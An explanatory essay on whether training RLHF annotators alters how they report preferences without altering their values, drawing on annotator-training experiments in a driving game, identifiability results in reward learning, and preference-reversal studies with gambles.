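# Can training people to express preferences differently leave their values untouched?

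## The claim that expression can change while values stay put

Companies train chatbots and other AI systems partly on human judgments, paying people known as annotators to compare or rate what the systems produce. Some researchers have also trained the annotators, so that their answers come in a form the learning algorithm can use. This is safe only if training can change how people report a preference without changing what they value. Most of the evidence on that assumption comes from psychologists and economists who were not studying AI. They asked people to choose, set prices, argue and rate.

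Sometimes people clearly do change what they express while their values stay put. In March 2022 the US Supreme Court voted 6–3 to reinstate the death sentence of Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, one of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombers. Justice Amy Coney Barrett opposes capital punishment but voted to reinstate it. In her memoir, according to Bloomberg Government's *Barrett Found Marathon Bomber Death Sentence Vote ‘Distasteful’* (2025), she calls the vote "distasteful to cast" but right. In remarks reported by The Texas Lawbook, she rejected the alternative of relying on weaker arguments because they led to a better result. Justice Kennedy (1989) wrote much the same in *Texas v. Johnson*, when the Court protected a man who had burned an American flag: "sometimes we must make decisions we do not like." Kennedy added that judges seldom mention such distaste. The votes alone don't show which judges liked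 the outcome.

Suppose a woman who has always liked full explanations takes a job reviewing an insurance company's letters to its customers. The company wants short letters, so for a year she marks the long ones down, and by the end of it she is trimming her emails to friends. She may not know herself whether her taste has changed or she has only become quick at applying the company's.

Research on people who enter new settings does not settle the question for her. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues followed police recruits, university students and Polish migrants to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited the new setting soon after they arrived, so if someone's values fit a job after a year, that fit may be what drew them to it. Values shifted most clearly among the migrants, whose work, home, language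 and company had all changed at once. One explanation the researchers offer is that people can pursue some values outside their job, as when a police officer who prizes independence finds it in a hobby. That is mildly good news for anyone who hopes to train annotators without changing their values. But the study measured very broad values, such as conformity and power, and the researchers expect narrower attitudes to change more easily. They cite engineering students who grew more punitive towards criminals during their degrees, while students of art and social science did not. An opinion about what makes a good letter is closer to such an attitude than to a broad value.

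### Values, questions and answers

A little vocabulary helps here. An *expression* is what a person says, chooses, rates or bids when someone asks for a preference. The *underlying value* is whatever in the person the expression is supposed to report; what that could be is itself in dispute. *Elicitation* is the procedure for asking, including the wording, the response format and the instructions. The *response rule* is the way a person turns values and a question into an answer. In symbols:

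y = f(v, q)

Here y is the expression, v the underlying value, q the question together with the rest of its elicitation, and f the response rule.

Suppose two people watch a clip of a man who buys a lottery ticket and wins, and then a clip of a man who keeps his money. Both viewers think winning is better than losing, and both think lottery tickets are a bad buy. When asked which clip they prefer, one picks the winner because she looks at the outcome, and the other picks the man who kept his money because he looks at the quality of the decision. They have the same v and face the same q but differ in f.

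The separation claim is that training replaces f with a new rule f′ and leaves v as it was, so that f(v, q) becomes f′(v, q). Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) make this claim explicitly in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, from which the lottery example is adapted. They write that their approach "does not seek to alter the human's unobserved reward function", which is a numerical description of how good each outcome is. Instead, it changes how people use that function to arrive at a preference. They trained people to judge routes in a simple driving game by a given rule, and the answers moved towards the rule. But "does not seek to" describes an aim, and the same movement could come from f(v′, q), where the value changes and the rule doesn't, or from a change in both.

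Barrett is a less helpful precedent than she seems, because her vote concerns what the law requires, while her opposition to the death penalty concerns what the law should be. A person can answer these two questions differently without any training or change in values. Some annotators are in the same position. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives the example of an annotator asked "Which best fits company policy?", who can answer without having any view of the policy. It takes a stronger assumption to train people, ask them "Which do you prefer?" exactly as before, and treat the new answer as a report of the old value.

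### How a system learns from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a widely used way to train AI systems on such answers. An annotator sees two outputs, such as two replies to the same request, and marks the better one. After many such comparisons, a program searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. This function gives every possible output a score. Finally, the developers adjust the system so that it tends to produce high-scoring outputs.

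To get from scores to choices, the program needs a formula for how people choose, called a *preference model*. The usual one is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r(A) is the score of output A. If the scores are equal, the annotator picks A half the time. If A is ahead by 1 she picks it 73% of the time, and if it is ahead by 2, 88%. In the earlier notation, r is the program's estimate of v and the preference model is the designers' guess at f. The program takes the guess for granted and solves for v, so any mistake about f ends up as a mistake about v. Under a formula which assumes that people score outcomes, the viewer who preferred the man without a ticket becomes evidence that winning money is a bad outcome.

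Training the annotator can also make the program's estimates wrong. Suppose she picked A over B 73% of the time before training and picks it 88% of the time afterwards. The program's estimate of A's lead doubles, from 1 to 2. But the lead may still be 1, and she may have become steadier in acting on it. If the difference in the formula is multiplied by a steadiness factor of 2, a lead of 1 also gives 88%. The comparisons determine only the product of lead and steadiness. The ambiguity does little harm here, because doubling every score doesn't change the ranking of outputs, but in the lottery case the ranking reverses. More comparisons of the same sort wouldn't help in either case, because they would only add values of y, and one cannot recover both f and v from those.

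Designers still have several reasons to train annotators. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are motivated by the mismatch just described. If people do not choose as the formula assumes, designers can improve the formula or train people to follow it. The researchers add that even a perfect description of how people choose might be awkward to compute with, in which case designers might prefer people to follow a more convenient rule.

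Annotators' labels can also be inconsistent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, instructions and interface design among the influences on annotators' judgments, notes that labels drift over time, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

Designers often want annotators to apply the designers' own standard. Coyne calls this "extension", meaning that annotators extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for. The OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, an early language model trained by RLHF, wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. According to Search Engine Land, Google's December 2019 guidelines similarly barred the people who rate its search results from relying on personal opinions or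 preferences. In 2022, by contrast, Anthropic's researchers mostly let their workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

The separation claim matters much less under extension than elsewhere. If a company wants its own standard applied, the accuracy of the product does not depend on what the annotators privately value, though they may still care how a year of the work affects them. The claim matters a great deal if the company says it has measured what people want. Unlike Barrett, who knew which question was before the Court, many annotators cannot be sure which of these jobs they are doing. Coyne points out that annotators cannot tell whose idea of helpfulness counts from an instruction to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless".

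### Four tests for a change of value

Suppose the letter reviewer's preference for short letters outlasts the job. She may have formed a habit of noticing length before anything else. She may have learned, for instance, that customers stop reading after the first page. In that case she still wants customers to understand, and has changed her mind only about how to achieve that. Or she may have come to value brevity for its own sake.

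A habit is a change in f, and a new value is a change in v. Learning is harder to classify because it depends on what v means. Learning leaves v unchanged if v is what she ultimately cares about. But if v is how good she takes each letter to be, which is closer to what a reward function over outputs records, then learning changes v, and the separation claim fails simply because she learned something.

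Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four signs that survey researchers use to check whether an answer reflects a real preference: it is stable over time, it stays the same when the question is reworded, it predicts what the person does, and it fits the person's related attitudes. These are good signs, but an annotator trained to apply somebody else's rule could show the first two. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly note that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" may give highly repeatable answers about something other than what the designers meant to ask.

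To detect a change of value one has to compare people before and after training, or trained people with untrained ones. Four tests of that kind are useful, and their names are labels of convenience, not terms from the literature. *Return* asks whether the old answer comes back when someone lifts the instruction. *Transfer* asks whether answers to untrained questions move as well. *Persistence* asks whether the change is still there days later. *Endorsement* asks whether the person agrees with the new answer when free not to. Roughly, one would expect the following:

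| What training left behind | Return | Transfer | Persistence | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with an instruction | At once | None | Only while the instruction holds | Not needed |
| A habit | Slow, or with effort | To questions that look alike | Yes, fading with disuse | Often lacking |
| Something learned about the object | No | Wherever the fact matters | Yes, while the belief lasts | Yes |
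| A new value | No | Wherever the value bears | Yes | Usually |

A quick return to the old preference is the best evidence for the separation claim. If the firm drops its rule and the reviewer goes straight back to preferring full letters, her old value probably survived the year, though she may remember what she used to say and want to seem consistent. A failure to return is much harder to interpret, as the history of American sentencing illustrates. From the late 1980s, federal judges had to sentence within ranges set by a commission, until the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory in January 2005. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, used the random assignment of cases within courthouses to compare judges who had worked under the binding ranges with judges who took office after the ranges became advisory.

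The newcomers were almost 5 percentage points more likely to sentence below the guideline range without a request from the prosecution. When requested sentences were included, the gap was 2 points and not statistically significant. The newcomers were also 2.4 points more likely to sentence above the range, which looks more like weaker influence from the guidelines than leniency, although this gap nearly disappeared when Yang excluded cases with mandatory minimum sentences. Yang interprets the results as a sign that the earlier appointees had become acculturated to the guidelines. *Free at Last?* (Yang, 2015) draws the same conclusion from racial disparities, which were larger among the later appointees. Both comparisons are between different judges rather than the same judges over time, so the newcomers may have differed from the start. "Acculturated" could mean that the earlier appointees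 had formed a habit, come to believe the ranges were sensible, or changed their view of what a crime deserves.

Transfer helps to show how general a change is. If the reviewer now also prefers short news articles and short lectures, she has learned more than a response to insurance letters. But this does not prove that her values changed, because habits spread between similar things, and a belief about readers' patience would apply to newspapers too. If the preference does not transfer, her values may still have changed, because a new value can be narrow.

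Checking whether a change persists rules out passing effects of an experiment, such as a recent instruction, a mood, or a wish to please the person in charge. It cannot distinguish a habit from a belief or a value, since all of them last. The check can also miss slow changes. Bardi and colleagues note that earlier studies found meaningful shifts in values when at least nine months separated the measurements. An hour of training could leave every value untouched at a follow-up a week later, and we would still learn little about the effects of a year of paid annotation.

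How much an endorsement shows depends largely on whether the person was "free not to" give it. An annotator who expects to lose work for disagreeing with the designers is not free in this sense, so her agreement is weak evidence. The wording of the question also matters. Barrett endorsed the vote but not the punishment, so one should ask the reviewer whether the short letter is better, not whether she applied the standard correctly.

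The sentencing judges show how easily a change in expression can be confused with a change in values. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 3% of federal district judges preferred the old binding rules and 75% favoured the advisory system. That suggests the guidelines still influenced some judges who did not want them to be binding again. Yet a judge can resent being compelled to follow the guidelines and still have come to think their ranges are about right. Even a better-worded question would leave another difficulty, because if training has given someone a new value, she will use that value to decide whether to endorse it.

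The four tests also don't separate a new value from a newly learned belief, as the last two rows of the table suggest. Telling them apart requires challenging the belief, for example by showing the reviewer good evidence that customers read long letters to the end. If she goes back to preferring long letters, she had acquired a belief about customers. If she still wants them short, she has a habit or a new value. Defending the preference would be some evidence of a value, while slight embarrassment about it would suggest a habit.

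## Training annotators to judge by a given rule

In the driving game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, a player steers a delivery van around a small grid of roads. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the round. Each move subtracts 1 point for fuel on ordinary road and 2 on brick, a coin adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1. Participants learned these point values by driving around practice maps. They then marked the better route in each of several pairs of short routes, mostly three moves long, as an annotator might with two chatbot replies.

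Unlike a chatbot's replies, the routes have an official score. The researchers knew what every coin and sheep was worth, so they could work out how a person following any given rule should answer and count how often real people answered that way.

### Two rules for comparing routes

*Partial return* is the sum of the points a route earns from its first move to its last. Most RLHF algorithms assume that people compare routes by partial return, so the score r(A) in the usual preference model becomes S(A), route A's partial return.

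Partial return ignores where a route leaves the driver. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding straight at the wall but has lost no points because it hasn't hit it yet. The other swerves clear but loses points for a scrape, so partial return ranks the first car higher.

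They proposed that people go by *regret* instead, which is the number of points a route gives up compared with the best possible driving from the same start. Let V(s) be the most points a driver can still earn from position s. For a route that starts at s, earns S points and ends at s′,

regret = V(s) − (S + V(s′))

and the formula for choices becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret(B) − regret(A)))

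A and B swap places because less regret is better. This definition works when each move has only one possible result. If chance plays a part, regret depends on what the driver could expect from each decision, so buying a lottery ticket is still a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

People seem to lean towards the regret rule without training. Knox and colleagues collected people's choices between routes in the delivery game and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did. They also proved that unlimited answers from someone who follows the regret rule are enough to recover a reward function with the same best play as that person's own. Partial return lacks this guarantee when people answer without randomness, when routes can differ in length, or when each route is a single move.

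Designers may still want partial return because it is much easier to compute. V depends on the payoffs the program is learning, so a program that uses regret must re-estimate V whenever its estimate of the payoffs changes. Knox and colleagues already suspected that people could answer according to either partial return or regret, and that training or interface design might push them towards one.

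### The same answer from a new rule or a new value

Suppose the van starts 5 moves from a destination worth 50, and each move costs 1. Paths A and B each take 3 moves. On path A, the van picks up two coins worth 1 each and ends 6 moves from the destination. On path B, it ends 2 moves away. Driving straight from the start to the destination would earn 50 − 5 = 45.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
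| Points on the path | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Most points still available at its end | 50 − 6 = 44 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Final score with perfect driving from there | 43 | 45 |
| Regret | 45 − 43 = 2 | 45 − 45 = 0 |

A leads by 2 points on partial return, so a person who follows that rule picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−2), or about 0.88. A person who follows the regret rule picks B with the same probability, because B leads by 2 points on regret.

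Now take an annotator who has always judged by regret. She goes through some training, and afterwards she picks A 88% of the time. The obvious explanation is that she has switched to partial return. But she may still be judging by regret and have come to like coins more. If a coin is worth c to her, A's lead under the regret rule is

(−3 + 2c + 44) − (−3 + 48) = 2c − 4

The value of the starting position cancels because both paths begin there. With c = 1 the lead is −2, which is her old preference for B. With c = 3 the lead is +2, and she picks A 88% of the time. This assumes that she can take each coin only once and that no later detour for coins is worthwhile. In the earlier notation, f′(v, q) and f(v′, q) produce the same y, so we can't tell from the label alone which one produced it.

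A second pair of paths could separate these two explanations. Suppose two 3-move paths lie in a part of the map without coins, and one ends nearer the destination. They have equal partial return, but the one that ends nearer has lower regret, whatever coins are worth. If the designer is sure that only the value of coins can have changed, this one extra question is enough.

Designers are rarely that sure, and sometimes extra questions don't help at all. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, start from the fact that a route's regret is the sum of the points its moves waste. A move's optimal advantage is minus the points it wastes. Replacing the payoffs in the partial-return formula with these values gives the regret formula for every pair of routes. An annotator who has learned to judge by regret therefore gives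 exactly the same answers as one who still adds up points but now cares about wasted moves instead of fuel and coins. Training towards regret could have produced either annotator, and no number of labels from the same game would show which.

The two annotators would judge differently if the payoffs changed. If coins became worth 5, the first would recalculate and start to favour detours, while the second would keep marking down the moves she had learned to dislike.

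Knox and colleagues prove that the best way to drive is the same under either set of scores, provided the program learns them exactly. The mix-up therefore hardly matters to someone who only wants a van that drives well, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know what the annotator cares about.

Economists have the same difficulty when they estimate preferences from behaviour, because they must fix some quantities by assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if such an assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will differ from the true ones "even though the model perfectly fits" what people did. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, accept that several reward functions may fit the feedback equally well. They propose choosing whatever performs best if the least favourable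 of these is the true one. That is sensible for building a system, but it does not establish which reward function the person has.

### How far behaviour can settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, paired with a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The person's complete behaviour π is then p(R). R corresponds to v in the earlier notation, and p to f.

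Their first theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. One could therefore claim that an annotator in the driving game wants to hit sheep, and attribute every sheep she avoids to a planner that acts against that desire, and even complete knowledge of her behaviour would not refute the claim.

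Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. Each explanation pairs what she wants with how she chooses, and they measured its simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. In one of the simplest pairs, the person wants nothing and behaves as she does by rote. In another, she wants only to do exactly what she does in each situation. Reversing both halves of a sensible pair, so that she hates everything she seemed to love and always picks what she likes least, leaves her behaviour unchanged and makes the description hardly any longer.

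The two researchers conclude that inferring preferences from behaviour requires what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply these. Using an earlier result, they argue that mistakes could be serious, because whatever an AI system does on a person's behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the loss at least half the maximum possible.

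The theorem is less damaging to ordinary research than it may sound. It allows every possible planner, including many that no psychologist would consider, and the fact that a strange explanation is possible is no evidence that it is true. The results about simplicity hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, a term with no settled definition. Armstrong and Mindermann's further claim, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. For example, they argue that any full account of human bias would have to state how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision.

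One can object that an explanation may be very detailed and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The arguments for the conjecture would also seem to imply that simplicity cannot help physicists separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial state, which would be surprising. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on the conjecture.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that people judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share some of the necessary assumptions. The four tests for a change of value also rely on such assumptions. A quick return to the old answers supports the separation claim only because values don't usually vanish and reappear on request. That assumption is easy to accept, but getting the answers needed to apply it is harder.

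### What moved the answers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues released the first version of their study, with three experiments, in January 2025. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 added two more. All five experiments randomly assigned participants to groups. Every participant learned the payoffs, and everyone outside the control group was also pushed towards a particular rule.

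The table shows the share of answers that picked the route the rule rates higher. Each cell gives the control group's figure first, then the figure for the group the researchers tried to influence.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers displayed beside the routes | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
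| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Wording of the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |
| Wording, in a game with chance | 10 | Not attempted | 65.9% → 61.2% |

In the experiment with displayed numbers, one group saw the partial return of each route and another saw its regret, under the name "opportunity cost". The control group saw only the routes. Everyone answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?", for between 35 and 50 pairs, and nobody received an instruction to use the numbers. They used them anyway, to judge by the large rise in agreement for both rules. The researchers offered this as a proof of concept, since in real annotation nobody knows the payoffs and so nobody could display such numbers. (A second round of collection brought the groups to 64, 65 and 50 people.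 A data-management error destroyed the record of how many others the researchers had excluded.)

A company could use training in practice. The researchers taught one group of participants to compute a route's partial return, which they called the "score so far", and had them practise on three routes with feedback. The participants then compared six pairs of routes before hearing any rule for comparing them. Next, the researchers told them to judge by the score so far, walked them through an example, and corrected them on six more pairs. Finally, the researchers advised them against other ways of judging, such as picking a route because the van looked likely to score well later, and gave them feedback on six last pairs.

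The regret group followed the same steps using the "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus the most points still available at the end of the route. Since the two routes in a pair always had the same start, the route with the higher possible final score also had less regret. All participants then judged 50 pairs without feedback on a map reserved for this task.

Agreement with partial return rose by 22 percentage points and agreement with regret by 7. The increase for regret was smaller largely because untrained participants already chose the route with less regret 69% of the time. Both trained groups agreed with their rule about 75% of the time. Arithmetic mistakes, tied routes and reluctance to follow the rule could all have kept that figure from being higher.

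Both increases were statistically significant at the 1% level, but the tests compare nearly 500 individual answers per group, and those answers came from ten people. One person's answers surely resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than the 1% level implies.

One of the later experiments repeated the training and then moved participants to a different game, in which a spaceship travels to Earth. Players lose 5 points for an ordinary move, 15 for an asteroid field and 100 for the worst ending, and gain 3 for a gold nugget. Participants learned these payoffs before they judged any routes. Training towards partial return still strongly affected their answers, but training towards regret had no detectable effect.

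The researchers suspect fatigue. On 7-point scales, the regret group reported more difficulty focusing than the partial-return group (2.4 against 1.2) and less skill at computing the quantity they had learned (4.6 against 6.0). The researchers also note that the control group's answers were already close to those the regret rule would give.

The success with partial return helps resolve the puzzle about coins. If the training had only made coins more attractive, people would have had no particular reason to get better at adding up asteroid fields and nuggets at unfamiliar prices. They seem to have learned a rule they could apply in a new setting. This supports one half of the separation claim, that training can change the response rule.

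Changing only the question had a much smaller effect. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", a second group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second wording raised agreement with partial return by 10 points, a significant difference. The third had no detectable effect on agreement with regret. The researchers chose these wordings by a vote among themselves, so others might work better.

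The last experiment added tunnels that teleport the van to another tunnel at random. With this randomness, regret no longer equals the *change in expected return*, which is a route's points plus the change in the driver's prospects from its start to its end. As with the lottery ticket, a lucky trip through a tunnel improves a route's change in expected return but not its regret.

Asking which path reflected better decision-making was meant to raise agreement with regret. Agreement instead fell from 65.9% to 61.2%, though the drop was not significant. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" barely raised agreement with the change in expected return, from 67.8% to 69.4%. On a finer measure, which accounts for how confidently each rule predicts each answer, the second question significantly improved the fit with regret, a rule it was not designed to encourage. A small change of wording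 can thus alter answers in unintended ways, which may matter to people who write annotation guidelines.

The researchers also fed the answers to learning algorithms, and in most cases the influenced answers led to good driving more often than the control group's did. Partial-return training in the original game was an exception. The answers fitted the formula better, but the algorithm often learned poor payoffs from them. The researchers attribute this to their randomly generated routes, too few of which reached the destination early. The results improved when they added 50 artificial answers about routes that did. These tests don't establish whether answers that fit the formula better are also better measurements.

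### Whether the values stayed put

The values in this study were unusually easy to preserve. The "reward function" was a list of point values that the researchers taught to everyone, and participants received a fixed fee however well the van did. The rules made a coin worth 1 point and a sheep minus 50, and learning to compare routes by their score so far gives someone no reason to forget or doubt those values. The woman who reviews insurance letters was never given a rule for how much a full explanation is worth, so if her view of that begins to drift, she has no rulebook to check it against.

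In an appendix, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also consider the worry that their methods merely taught people the payoffs better. They reply that they had excluded everyone with a poor grasp of the game. They also argue that if one group simply knew the payoffs better, both formulas should fit its answers better than they fit the other groups' answers. In the three original experiments, however, each formula best fitted the answers of the group that the researchers had steered towards it. They concede that some extra learning may have occurred, but expect its effect to be minor.

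This is a good answer to the worry as they state it, but it does less to rule out the possibility that the groups learned different things. Regret training included practice in working out how many points a position could still yield, which teaches people about the game as much as it teaches them a rule for judging routes. The researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial-return group for poor comprehension or inattention, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. That difference is consistent with the groups having learned different things, though with so few people it may be chance.

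The appendix's argument also could not reveal a change of value. The calculation behind it uses the taught payoffs for every participant and adjusts only their overall scale. An annotator who had come to value coins at 3 would be treated as valuing them at 1, and her unusual answers would be attributed to her rule. The comprehension survey would probably not detect the change either, because its questions covered what happens when the van hits a sheep or a house, and whether driving into a roadblock is ever a good choice, but not how much anything was worth to her.

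A more serious problem is that the trained groups answered a different question from the controls. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The group trained in partial return answered "which path has the highest score so far?", and the regret group answered a similar question about the biggest possible final score. A participant can work out which score is higher without preferring either path, as with Coyne's question about company policy. The researchers changed q along with f, so their training results don't show how trained people would answer a plain question about preference, which is what the separation claim is about.

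The experiment with displayed numbers is better in this respect because all its groups answered the same question. But the numbers were still on the screen when people answered, so it shows only what a prompt does while it is present.

None of the experiments included a round of questions after the instruction had ended, though one would have been easy to add. The trained participants had judged six pairs before they heard of the rule, which gave a small baseline for each of them. A few more pairs at the end, with the question "Which path do you prefer?", would have shown whether they went back to judging much as they had before. If the partial-return group had promptly returned to favouring routes with less regret, the separation claim would have had real support, at least for a half-hour session with a game.

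The closest thing to such a test is a question in the final survey, where the researchers reminded trained participants of the rule and asked how often they had agreed with it, from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. In the new game, the averages were 4.8 and 6.6. People who had learned to judge by the score so far followed that rule in three out of four answers, but their agreement with it was close to the middle of the scale. They seem to have complied without fully endorsing the rule, as one would expect if they still thought that a good route leaves the van well placed.

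The high figure for regret is less informative. Untrained people already lean towards regret, so the regret group may have been agreeing with a view they already held. Participants may also want to please the researchers who pay them, which would push both averages up and makes the lukewarm 4.2 the more believable of the two. But each group had only ten people, and nobody measured how far they agreed with either rule before the training. An average of 4.2 could mean that their opinion of partial return had not changed, or that it had risen from 3.

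## Different answers to the same choice under different questions

In the driving game, the trained groups answered a different question from the controls, so the question alone could have moved some of their answers. Psychologists have studied that possibility since the 1960s by asking one person for the same preference in two ways, usually with bets. The best-known pair is this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
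|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 35 in 36 to win $4 | 1 in 36 to lose $1 | (35 × 4 − 1 × 1) / 36 ≈ $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 to win $16 | 25 in 36 to lose $1.50 | (11 × 16 − 25 × 1.50) / 36 ≈ $3.85 |

The two bets have almost equal average payoffs, so a preference between them depends on how someone weighs a near-certain small prize against an unlikely large one. Many people pick the safer bet when asked which they would rather play. Later the experimenter tells them that they own a ticket for each bet and asks for the lowest price they would accept for each ticket. Many of the same people ask more for the long shot, perhaps $5.50 compared with $3.50 for the safer bet, a pattern called *preference reversal*.

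If a person's price for a bet is the sum of money exactly as good to her as the bet, then the long shot is as good as $5.50 and the safer bet is as good as $3.50. She prefers $5.50 to $3.50, yet she chose the safer bet over the long shot. Either her preferences are circular, or her prices and her choice don't reflect the same preference. The second possibility violates *procedure invariance*, the principle that equivalent methods of asking should put the options in the same order. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, lists it among the basic assumptions of rational theories of choice. In the earlier notation, a change in q may turn the answer from a pick into a price, but it shouldn't change which option ranks higher.

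### From the laboratory to a casino

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had noticed that people's choices between bets depended mostly on the probabilities, while the prices they put on bets depended mostly on the amounts of money. They predicted that people would sometimes choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, and tested this with pairs in which one bet had the better odds and the other the bigger prize. They reported three experiments with students in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). The table also includes a fourth, which they ran in Las Vegas.

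| Participants and stakes | Chose the safer bet, then priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, then priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% of safer-bet choices | 6% of long-shot choices |
| 66 students, imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real play, selling prices | 56% | 11% |
| 44 casino players, own money, selling prices | 81% | 10% |

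In the first experiment, the students did about an hour of other work between choosing bets and pricing them. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed on every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. The students also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they picked, from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). The ratings averaged about 3 whether or not they later reversed, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

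Carelessness could produce some reversals, so Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each person has one true order and sometimes misreports it. Let p be the probability that someone truly prefers the safer bet. Let a and d be the shares of consistent answers (the safer bet ahead both times, or the long shot both times), and b and c the shares of the two kinds of reversal. If mistakes are equally likely whichever bet the person prefers, the error rates cancel and

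p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

In the first experiment, a = 0.085, b = 0.425, c = 0.031 and d = 0.459, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. No value of p fits the data, because p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, reached at p = ½. Even p = ½, the closest fit, would require the two kinds of reversal to be equally common, but one was almost fourteen times as common as the other.

The 14 students in the third experiment had good reason to be careful. They met the experimenter one at a time, played the bets for real, and took home between 80 cents and $8. They answered each question three times, and before the last answer the experimenter reminded them of the first two and invited them to reconsider. The selling procedure also rewarded honesty. A student named the lowest price she would accept for a bet, and then a roulette wheel determined an offer. If the offer was at least as high as her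 price, she sold the bet at the offered amount. Otherwise she played it. Someone who values a bet at $3 but asks for $5 will miss an offer of $4 and have to play a bet she values less. Still, 11 of the 14 students reversed at least once in the predicted direction.

For the casino version, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, analysed 53 complete games played by 44 volunteers at the Four Queens in Las Vegas. Each volunteer bought 250 chips worth 5 to 25 cents each. A professional dealer ran the game, and seven of the players were dealers themselves. Across all the games, players chose the safer bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases they later put a higher price on the long shot.

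The casino game also tested whether players asked high prices just to keep the bets and enjoy more action. Half of the bets were bad ones that a player could expect to lose. Each was the mirror image of a good bet, so the long shot now carried a large possible loss. Players could pay the dealer to take a bad bet from them, and a taste for action would make them offer less. Instead, in 76% of the cases in which players had chosen the long shot over the other bad bet, they offered more to get rid of the long shot. The large sum again dominated the price, even though it was now a possible loss.

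The economists David Grether and Charles Plott were not convinced, and in 1979 they published experiments designed "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Slovic recounts that they listed thirteen objections and possible flaws, one being that the earlier experimenters were psychologists, which might have led participants to behave oddly. According to Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, one group received a flat $7. Another played for real money, but only on one decision drawn at random at the end, so that winnings from one bet could not change anyone's attitude to the next. People reversed 56% of their choices of the safer bet without incentives and 70% with them.

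Grether and Plott also suspected that the word "sell" makes people ask, out of habit, for more than they would accept. Instead of a selling price, they asked for the exact sum that the person would value as much as the bet, and found about as many reversals. Other economists then raised the stakes or put the cash on participants' desks before they began. Reversals became somewhat rarer but remained common. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

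### A student explains his prices

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 students who had reversed in the third experiment and pressed them to change their answers. Six changed them after a little persuasion, three only after a demonstration that their answers could cost them money, and two refused.

In one transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student considered the pair of bets at the start of this section, with the dollars converted to points, so that the safer bet could win 400 and the long shot 1,600. He had chosen the safer bet all three times, but had finally priced it at 400 and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein showed him that if he acted on these answers, he would pay her 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safer bet, which he preferred, and sell that back to her for 401. She would then have both bets again and 149 of his points, and could repeat the cycle as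 often as she liked. He saw this at once and conceded that his answers were inconsistent.

But he didn't want to give up either answer. He could become consistent by cutting his price for the long shot to 399, but he said he wouldn't really be willing to part with it for that. Or he could switch his choice to the long shot, but he said he wouldn't be happier playing it.

He explained the 550 by saying that the long shot gave him about a one-third chance of winning, and 550 is about a third of 1,600. This leaves out the losses. An 11-in-36 chance of winning 1,600 points is worth about 489 on average, and a 25-in-36 chance of losing 150 takes away about 104, which leaves about 385. But when he explained his *choice*, his main reason was the two-thirds chance of losing. He seems to have known all the relevant facts about the bet throughout and to have used different ones for the two tasks.

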